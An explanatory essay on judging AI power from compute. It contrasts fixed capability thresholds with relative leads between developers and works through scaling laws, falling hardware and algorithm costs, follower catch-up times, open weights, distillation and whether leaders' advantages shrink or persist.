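# Capability thresholds and relative leads: two ways to judge AI power from computing power

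## What are the two ways of judging AI power from compute?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable models have usually been among those that took the most compute to make, so governments, companies and researchers often treat the compute that a country or firm controls as a rough measure of its power in AI. "Power" here can mean the ability to do a particular thing with AI, such as write software that breaks into a bank's network, or it can mean a lead over rivals. A country or firm can have enough compute to write that software but far too little to keep pace with the leading developers, and even the one with the most compute may be unable to do a particular thing it wants to do.

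### Compute, training and inference

"Compute" means both the hardware (specialised chips and the data centres around them) and the amount of calculation it performs. The usual unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens a quantity of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second would be the car's speed. A small cluster of chips that runs for a year can therefore perform as many operations as a large cluster that runs for a month. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary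 of a government-initiated scientific assessment.

Developers use compute at two stages, training and inference. Training starts with pre-training, in which a program runs enormous quantities of text through a large language model and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for good answers, which teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Inference is running the finished model to reply to users' requests. A single reply takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use far more compute on inference than its developer used on training. Inference also affects what a model can do, and developers have lately improved results through what the *International AI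 Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more compute on intermediate steps before giving a final answer.

Published figures for training compute need care because there is no agreed standard for measuring it. The law journal article points out that most estimates count only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so careful estimates for the same model can differ.

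### Why more training compute has tended to give better models

The case for using compute as a measure rests on scaling laws, patterns that researchers found by training models of many sizes. They relate training compute to loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions. When developers increase compute, parameters and training data together, loss on unseen text falls smoothly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a raw model can compress the information in text, and notes that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds later. Developers acted on the scaling laws, and the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

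A model's loss can fall without giving it a useful new ability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use "performance" for a directly measured quantity such as loss and "capability" for the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance improves continuously, but a capability may appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which makes steady improvement look sudden because a model earns no credit for getting four digits of a five-digit sum right. They may well be right about how models learn, but all-or-nothing marking is often the right way to judge what a model is useful for, because a sum with one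 wrong digit is still wrong and a hacking program that almost works does not gain access.

Compute is an imperfect guide even to performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compared how efficiently models turned training compute into benchmark scores. Among the models of ten main developers, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Training compute varied far more, by a factor of 1,321 between the 5th and 95th percentiles. A thousandfold gap in compute is therefore good evidence about which of two models is stronger, but a fivefold gap is weak evidence. According to a company statement discussed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The largest training runs anywhere had probably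 passed that figure a year earlier.

### A fixed ability or a place in the ranking

An absolute capability threshold is the level of ability a model needs to do a particular thing, whatever other models can do. A relative lead is how far one actor is ahead of its rivals, which can be measured in compute, in capability, or in the months a rival would need to catch up.

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from firms that run an outdated version of a file-transfer program. It needs a model good enough to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the program to get in. With such a model, the group gets in even if a laboratory elsewhere has a much better one, unless somebody has already used the better model to find and repair the flaw. "Can write an exploit for this flaw" is therefore a cleaner threshold than "can break into this company", because the company's defences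 may improve as models do.

A trading firm, by contrast, uses a model to predict small price movements and earns money by acting on them before others do. Pilz and colleagues note that even a marginal advantage in speed can let a trader exploit tiny inefficiencies in a market. If a competitor finds the same mispriced share first, its trades correct the price before the firm can profit. The firm can therefore double its model's accuracy in a year and still lose money if its competitors improve more.

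A threshold reward goes to every actor whose model has at least a fixed level of quality, so all of them may receive it, or none. A purely positional reward depends only on rank and goes to the actor with the best model, however good or bad that model is. If every model improves by the same amount, more actors may reach the threshold, but the ranking and the distribution of positional rewards stay the same.

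In chess, almost all that matters is being better than the opponent. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, list it with trading, law and entertainment as fields where a small lead can bring disproportionate rewards. Most rewards depend on both relative lead and absolute capability. A law firm may need a better model than the other side's to win a contested case, but only a good enough one to draft a routine lease. When firms compete for market share, the market may also grow as models improve, so the firm in second place still ends up richer than before.

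A developer's rank does not always show whether it can train a model with a given capability. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each spending a constant amount on training while the technology improves. At the start, none of them can train a model with a certain "Capability X", though the large investor is well ahead of the others. By the end, even the individual can, although the large investor's models are substantially better. Judging by rank alone would overrate the investor at the start and underrate the individual at the end.

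Inference compute can also determine whether an actor crosses a threshold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated computer network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models completed it only when testers allowed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Two groups with the same model could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold if their budgets differ. A claim that an actor has a capability is incomplete unless it includes how much inference the actor can pay for.

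"Threshold" has another meaning in law, where a compute threshold is the amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, at which a duty begins, for example to report a model or evaluate it for dangers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first one, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. The EU's AI Act contains another. A capability threshold concerns what the finished model can do. Legislators use compute as a stand-in for that ability, but a model may have it with less compute than the legal threshold.

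### The precedent in nuclear strategy

Cold War strategists argued over a similar distinction. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that a state needs a second-strike force, one that can survive an attack and still retaliate, and that once this force can inflict damage no attacker would accept, further warheads add nothing. "More is not better if less is enough", Waltz (1981) wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz applied the argument only to deterrence and granted that states must compare forces that exist to fight other forces. Those who sought superiority replied that a state must do more than deter attacks on its own territory. The strategist Colin Gray, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (1982), argued that the United States might have to escalate to rescue allies who were losing a conventional war. In Gray's view, a president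 could not responsibly do so without the means to dominate the escalation and limit the damage at home, so equal strength would mean paralysis. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, later examined fifty-two pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win. Kroenig (2013) explained this in an online exchange with critics by saying that a superior state expects to lose less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. The finding depends on how superiority is defined. Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) presents an analysis in which the advantage appears when a single extra warhead counts as superiority but disappears when the stronger side must have at least twice as many. Where the gap was eighteenfold or more, the weaker state deterred the stronger one 82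 per cent of the time. Nuclear crises are too rare for any of these statistics to settle the matter.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the second strike, so Waltz's conclusion that a surplus is useless does not automatically apply to it. But his question of how much is enough is still useful, and the answer depends on what the actor wants to do and whether an opponent's strength affects how much it needs.

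### What falling costs might change

The distinction matters in practice because a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability. Better chips also lower the price of each operation. Pilz and colleagues infer that more actors become able to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and that a given budget buys better performance for everyone, including the leaders (the performance effect).

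Their model thus supports the claim that gains in efficiency make it possible to reach an absolute capability threshold with less compute, but do not reduce the relative lead that comes from having more compute. The claim about thresholds matters in practice only where compute was the obstacle. A group that lacks laboratory skill, for example, may gain little from cheaper training. The claim about leads would fail if models reached a level beyond which further improvement had no use, or if followers could copy the leaders' models instead of matching their spending.

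## Why can falling costs spread a capability without closing the gap?

Pilz and colleagues adapted their model from an earlier one about data. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked what would happen if AI systems could learn the same things from fewer examples. They concluded that large technology companies' stores of user data would do less to keep smaller firms out of the market, and that those firms could build products that had been beyond them. But the companies with the most data would also get better systems, and they often have more to gain from the improvement. For example, a feature that makes people use a service 5 per cent more is worth far more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand.

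Pilz and colleagues put money spent on compute in the place of data, and most of the reasoning carries over.

### The model

A developer invests i dollars in compute for a training run. The chips on sale at the time determine how many operations, b, the money buys. The training methods of the time determine the performance, p, that the developer gets from those operations:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

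Here f_h is hardware price performance (operations bought per dollar) and f_a is algorithmic efficiency (the performance obtained from a given number of operations). Pilz and colleagues assume that the developer has enough training data, that more compute gives better performance, and that chips and algorithms both improve over time.

The access effect and the performance effect both follow from these equations. A developer who spends the same amount next year gets more operations, and each operation achieves more, so the model is better. A developer who only wants to match this year's model can spend less. On a graph of performance against spending, better chips and algorithms shift the whole curve up for a given level of spending (the performance effect) and left for a given level of performance (the access effect).

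Falling costs don't change the ranking of developers, because in any one year performance rises with spending along the same curve for all of them. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that greater efficiency would therefore change nothing in a pure winner-take-all market, provided that everyone could use the same algorithms. The bigger spender's lead in performance depends on the shape of the curve, which the model doesn't specify. If the curve flattens at high levels of spending, the gap in performance can shrink while the gap in spending stays the same.

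In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image-recognition program that correctly classified 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. By 2021 it cost $5. A student could then afford training that had once needed a small research budget, but someone with $1,000 could still pay for 200 times as much training as a student with $5.

In Pilz and colleagues' example, the large investor, the company and the individual reach Capability X one at a time. One round of progress in chips and algorithms takes the large investor past the threshold, while the others' models improve but remain too weak. For a while, only the large investor can profit from the capability. A second round of progress lets the company train a model with Capability X, and a third lets the individual do so. By then the large investor may have discovered a Capability Y that nobody else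 can reproduce.

Falling costs can concentrate a capability in a few firms before they spread it. Tucker and colleagues gave the example of driverless cars, which could not become a mass product until they performed well enough. If an advance brings only one or two firms over that threshold, those firms have the market to themselves until the next advance.

When a capability is dangerous, the time available to prepare is the time between the large investor achieving it and the individual achieving it. Leading developers could use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before others learn to exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

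### How fast costs have fallen

The newest figure for chips comes from Epoch AI, which divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the amount buyers spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 per cent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Price performance barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The calculation uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, so the gains in real training runs can be larger or smaller.

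Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated a sixfold gain each year by first combining results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Its researchers then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when nothing else changes, because Meta had trained each family with the same recipe at several sizes. They attributed the improvement over time that compute did not explain to better algorithms and data. The estimate varies widely by family, from about fivefold a year with the original Llama and fourfold with Llama 2 to twentyfold with Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

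An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found gains equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or roughly tripling it each year. Policy papers still often use that figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, combines it with a 1.3-fold yearly gain in hardware. But the data behind it end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss the later gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, whose error bars together range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is about tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Its author suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. This makes little difference to what a follower can do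 with its budget, provided it can get the data.

Some of these estimates measure progress at the frontier, while others measure how quickly followers can reproduce what the frontier has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, measures the second. For a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, the author tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had produced each score. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall in this requirement was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The results for single scores ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Developers may also have tuned later models to the benchmarks. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the coming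 year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. When asked for a forecast, the same critic predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one of the scores, so the two disagreed more about the method's reliability than about the likely speed.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* allows a comparison of small models and leading ones from late 2022 to early 2025. The researchers tracked the smallest model that could score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the training compute needed fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Meanwhile, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, and this increase could explain the entire rise in the top score. The 5,000-fold figure depends on an outside estimate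 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but scale remained the main driver when the researchers left such estimates out. The data stop in March 2025 and exclude models trained to reason at length. Most of Anthropic's training runs for its 2026 models were modest in size, which suggests that efficiency has since mattered more at the frontier.

A follower also has to pay to run a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The price of running the leading models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models were bigger and wrote out longer chains of reasoning. A user could therefore get last year's best result for a fraction of the price, but had to pay more each year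 to keep getting the best result available.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites much larger price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These figures are a poor measure of algorithmic progress because prices also fall when chips improve, when sellers change what they charge, and when developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these influences by dividing out hardware gains and looking only at open-weight models, which leave little room for a mark-up because any company can host them. After these adjustments, prices still fell about threefold a year.

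### What the rates mean for a follower

Suppose that a capability costs $100 million to train today. A leading developer can afford this, but a follower has only $1 million a year. Assume that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, slightly less than Epoch AI's latest estimate, and that algorithms improve sixfold. The cost then falls by a factor of g = 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 a year, and after t years it is $100 million divided by g^t. The follower can pay once g^t reaches 100, so the wait in years is

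t = ln(100) / ln(g)

which comes to about 2.2 years. With the older, threefold estimate for algorithms, g is 4.2 and the wait is 3.2 years.

Because the cost falls exponentially, even followers with very small budgets do not have to wait long. Every tenfold cut in the budget adds only 1.1 years at the faster rate, so an individual with $10,000 could train the model after 4.3 years. A follower who started with nothing and saved $1 million a year could train it after 1.9 years, almost entirely because of the falling price. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes a possible endpoint where a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

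Meanwhile the leader continues to spend $100 million a year, and each of its dollars gains as much as each of the follower's. Measured by what $1 million could achieve at the start, the follower has 1 × g^t after t years and the leader has 100 × g^t. The factor g^t cancels from the ratio, which stays at 100 to 1. Both developers pay the same price for chips, so the ratio of their effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency) is also 100 to 1, both at the start and on the day the follower acquires the capability.

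In Epoch AI's model, a capability score built from benchmarks rises by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, which suggests that a hundredfold advantage in compute adds about 0.77 points. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 points. By this measure, the follower is still more than a generation of models behind, even though it can do what the leader did 2.2 years earlier.

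### When budgets grow

Leaders have raised their spending. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. If the leader in the example raises its training budget at that rate while the follower's stays at $1 million, the leader will have about 725 times as much effective compute when the follower reaches the threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs have risen faster, by 3.5-fold a year, which would make the ratio about 1,500.

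The wait and the final ratio both depend on how fast algorithms improve. The table holds fixed the 1.4-fold yearly gain from chips and the 2.5-fold growth in the leader's spending.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in cost (g) | Follower's wait | Leader's advantage in effective compute at the end of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the best-guess interval from Epoch AI) | 2.8-fold | 4.5 years | about 6,000 to 1 |
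| 3-fold (older estimate from Epoch AI) | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years | about 1,900 to 1 |
| 6-fold (benchmark estimate from Epoch AI) | 8.4-fold | 2.2 years | about 725 to 1 |
| 10-fold (best guess from Epoch AI) | 14-fold | 1.7 years | about 500 to 1 |
| 50-fold (high end of the best-guess interval from Epoch AI) | 70-fold | 1.1 years | about 270 to 1 |

Faster progress gives the leader less time to extend its lead before the follower reaches the threshold. But even with 50-fold progress a year, the ratio between them is above 100 when the follower gets there, because shared progress doesn't reduce it. The follower can reduce it only by raising spending faster than the leader. If the follower doubled its budget every year, it would reach the threshold after 1.6 years. By then the leader, whose budget would still be growing 2.5-fold a year, would be ahead by about 144 to 1. If both budgets grew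 at the same rate, the ratio would stay at 100.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that spending cannot grow exponentially forever. Once the leader's budget levels off, its advantage in compute stops growing, but it shrinks only if the follower's budget keeps rising. A shortage of good training data could hurt the leader sooner, because extra operations are of little use without suitable data. In that case, an actor with exclusive access to good data might gain more than one with more chips.

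### When efficiency gains are unequal

g also cancels only if both developers benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. In practice, leaders often benefit first. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips and may pay less for computing power than their customers do. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. The comparison favors Google because it uses Google's own procurement cost but the price Nvidia charges its customers. Still, Google does get its chips at roughly that cost.

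If the leader's efficiency improves 8.4-fold a year and the follower's only sixfold, the follower waits 2.6 years instead of 2.2. The leader's advantage also grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, even if neither spends more. Such a difference is plausible. Techniques particular to one company contributed about as much as techniques shared across the field to the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some improvements also save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs.

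Followers may have efficiency advantages of their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Scarcity may push such developers to try riskier and more efficient designs. But researchers need compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and the richest companies can also pay the most for talent. The essay therefore argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to invent better methods faster than the leaders do.

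Copying other developers' methods is cheaper than inventing new ones and can be quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several competitors produced their own within months, some with much less training compute. But leaders can copy too, especially from followers who publish their work. And a follower that learns a secret today still has to complete a training run, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. On this evidence, copied methods probably shorten the delay but don't make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

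### Ways to get a capability without the original training

Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that actors can use only the models they have trained. Most people who use AI have never trained a model and instead pay a developer for access, either through a product or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers. A small firm can thus have a capability on the day a leader releases it. However, the developer keeps the model on its own machines and can monitor requests, refuse some of them or close the account. Paid access therefore makes it easy to get a capability the developer wants to sell, but may not provide one it tries to block.

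A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Anyone can then download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it, including its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. At that pace, the follower in the worked example would wait about four months instead of 2.2 years, and could spend the $1 million on chips to run the model. The average covers general ability, so the delay for any one dangerous skill may be longer or shorter. The delay also depends on wealthy developers being willing to give their models away, and they sometimes change their minds. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, but the company later backed away from them.

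Open weights also make older levels of ability cheap to use. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer estimates that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than a leading one.

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer still pays for training, but the stronger model supplies worked answers that would otherwise have taken far more compute to produce. DistilBERT, an early example, is a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI notes that it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute.

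DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its R1 model by using its outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. In Epoch AI's comparison, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3, and 62.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions, against R1's 71.5. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics but only 33.8 per cent in science. For mathematics, distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude. The essay's author guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute by a factor of several but does not eliminate it.

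Distillation thus helps more with reaching a threshold than with closing a general lead. Somebody who wants one narrow skill can accept a model that is poor at everything else, whereas a rival of the leading developers has to match them on many skills. Distillation can still narrow the gap in the worked example, because a follower that learns from the leader's outputs gains efficiency that the leader does not, so g no longer cancels. This may be partly why MIRI's estimates for catching up are so much higher than most estimates for the frontier. If the follower's algorithmic efficiency improved 20-fold a year, its wait would fall to 1.4 years. The leader can limit such gains by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers.

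A thief can avoid the training cost altogether. Pilz and colleagues mention competitors, states and major terrorist groups as actors who might break into a company's systems and copy the weights of its best model. Theft could bring a follower level with the leader immediately, since the stolen model may be one that the leader has not released. But without the compute to train a successor, the follower would fall behind again with the leader's next model. In the meantime, having fewer chips, it could run fewer copies of the stolen model than the leader could.

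A follower with a copied model can do whatever that model can do. If the follower needed only one of those capabilities, its lack of training compute no longer matters. But the leader has the same model or a better one. To get ahead, the follower would have to improve the copy faster than the leader improves the original, which requires compute.

### Ceilings and contests

Pilz and colleagues also describe how falling costs can close the gap when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has barely improved them since. At such a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leader while the access effect continues for everyone else, so followers catch up. The task can also set the ceiling. For example, a voice-controlled device that only has to understand a fixed set of commands gains nothing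 from a model that recognises rare words better. Rapidly diminishing returns have much the same effect, even without a definite limit.

Further improvement can still matter when a score is close to its maximum. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly with probability p. The expected number of successes before the first error is p / (1 − p). When accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, this number rises from 99 to 999. The gain looks small on a scale that ends at 100, but it could decide whether a company lets the system work without supervision. A score with a maximum can therefore obscure a lead that would be clear on an unbounded measure.

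The leader may also keep its customers after it loses its technical advantage. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes switching to an equally good competitor inconvenient. Early profits can also pay for larger operations with lower costs. In such markets, a follower that matches the leader's performance is still too late to earn what the leader earned.

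In zero-sum contests such as trading, where one side gains only what the other loses, Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to stay dominant even if their models are only marginally better. A ceiling on performance removes this advantage only if the competing models become equally good at everything that affects the result. Even then, the side with more compute can run more copies of its model or run them faster.

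## Does the leader's advantage shrink or last as all models improve?

The performance advantage from a hundredfold lead in compute depends on how compute turns into performance and on the scale used to measure it. In 2025, three MIT researchers argued that the leader's advantage would shrink until it hardly mattered. A year later, they and two colleagues showed that the same models' advantage can shrink on one measure and grow forever on another.

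### The gap in loss

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two hypothetical developers who each start with $1,000 to train a model. The fixed-budget developer spends $1,000 on every later model, while the frontier developer raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. For both developers, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (1.4 × 2.8), and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold (3.92 × 3.57).

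The researchers converted compute into loss with a published scaling law:

L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Here C is effective compute in FLOP. Loss cannot fall below 1.7. Even a perfect model would make some errors, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Any loss above 1.7 is reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

At the start, $1,000 pays for about 10^20 FLOP, which gives both developers a reducible loss of 0.85. The formula then gives these figures:

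| Years | Frontier developer's advantage in compute | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap in loss | Ratio of reducible losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | 70 to 1 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 580 to 1 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 340,000 to 1 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

The gap widens at first because the frontier developer's loss falls faster. It peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. By then the frontier developer has removed most of the loss that compute can remove, so further spending reduces it only a little, while the fixed-budget developer's loss can still fall a lot. After ten years the gap is down to 0.09, even though the frontier developer spends about $340 million on a model and its rival spends $1,000.

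The time of the peak follows from setting the rate of change of the gap to zero:

t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i)

where g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for chips, algorithms and the frontier developer's spending, and α is the exponent 0.155. The result depends heavily on α. With 0.057, the value from an older scaling law, the peak comes after roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues call the years of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few big developers.

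The researchers expect faster convergence among people who only run models. Under their assumptions, a fixed budget pays for a model nine times larger each year, until the user can afford to run the leader's own model. Public leaderboard data were consistent with this, as the best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had drawn closer to the best models at any price. For training, the researchers used a model's size as a stand-in for its training compute. The gap looked constant or even growing, and they judged the data inconclusive.

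It is also hard to say whether a gap of 0.09 is small. Gundlach and colleagues suggest interpreting it by how much human text an ideal observer would need to see to decide, with a 5 per cent chance of error, which of two models predicts that text better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 after ten years. The models are harder to tell apart by then, but an ideal observer could still do it from a sentence or two.

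### Which measures converge

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, replaced loss with any measure of performance, P(C), that varies smoothly with compute and never falls as compute rises. The second condition is reasonable because a developer can discard a new model that is worse than its old one. Suppose that two developers start with the same compute, C₀, and that each year the follower's effective compute grows by a factor a and the leader's by a larger factor b, both above 1. After t years, the gap between them is

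P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀)

The researchers call the measure "meek" if this gap tends to zero for every choice of a, b and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise. A mighty measure's gap may settle at a constant rather than grow.

The first theorem is that every measure with a ceiling is meek. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores rise towards the same ceiling and the gap between them shrinks towards zero. This happens however much faster the leader grows, as long as the follower keeps improving. The 2025 result is a special case, because loss has a floor, which acts as a ceiling on performance.

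For measures without a ceiling, the test is whether P grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Taking the logarithm once turns the two developers' compute into t log a + log C₀ and t log b + log C₀. Both now grow in a straight line, and the ratio between them approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. A measure equal to log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap, which would be about 0.66 at the growth rates in the example. Anything slower converges, and anything at least as fast does not. (The theorem also requires that the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls, which rules out measures that alternate forever between spurts and stalls.)

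Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when C goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. If a measure rises in line with log C, the gap grows by the same amount every year, and if it rises in line with a power of C, the gap grows exponentially. Epoch AI's capability score rises with log C, so the frontier developer in the example would pull ahead by 0.21 points a year on that score, or the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 every 2.6 years.

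Fogelson and colleagues also proved that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, although convergence takes longer. The definitions apply to inference budgets too. If a model makes many attempts at each problem and a checker picks out the correct ones, the share of problems solved cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a developer with a slowly growing token budget eventually catches up on that measure. The researchers leave open what happens when one developer has more compute for both training and inference.

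### The same ability on two scales

Most abilities have both a bounded and an unbounded measure. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so as models improve, this engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest possible project at a tolerable risk of failure, and will keep benefiting from a bigger model.

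Reliability shows how the two measures are related. If an answer is T tokens long and the model's reducible loss is L, the chance of getting every token right is roughly e^(−LT). When errors are rare, the error rate ε is about L × T, so it falls in proportion to reducible loss. Accuracy, 1 − ε, cannot exceed 100 per cent, but inverse error, 1/ε, can grow without limit. Engineers often count it in "nines", so 99 per cent reliability is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three.

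The ratio of reducible losses in the table is therefore also the ratio of inverse errors. It rises from 1.9 when the gap in loss peaks to 7.2 after ten years, while the gap itself falls by more than half. The frontier developer gains a nine of accuracy, a tenfold cut in errors, every 5.6 years, and the fixed-budget developer does so every 10.9 years. Both approach perfect accuracy, but the fixed-budget developer's model makes more and more errors for each one the frontier model makes. Even if the leader stops raising its budget, it keeps part of this advantage. As long as the curve holds, a developer with a constant hundredfold lead in compute makes about half as many errors as its rival.

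In chess, players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. An engine rated 800 points above the human world champion should score about 99.0 per cent against the champion, and one rated 1,200 points above should score 99.9 per cent. Measured against the champion, the two engines are almost equal, but the stronger should score 91 per cent against the weaker. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so a player needs a supercomputer only against an opponent who also has one.

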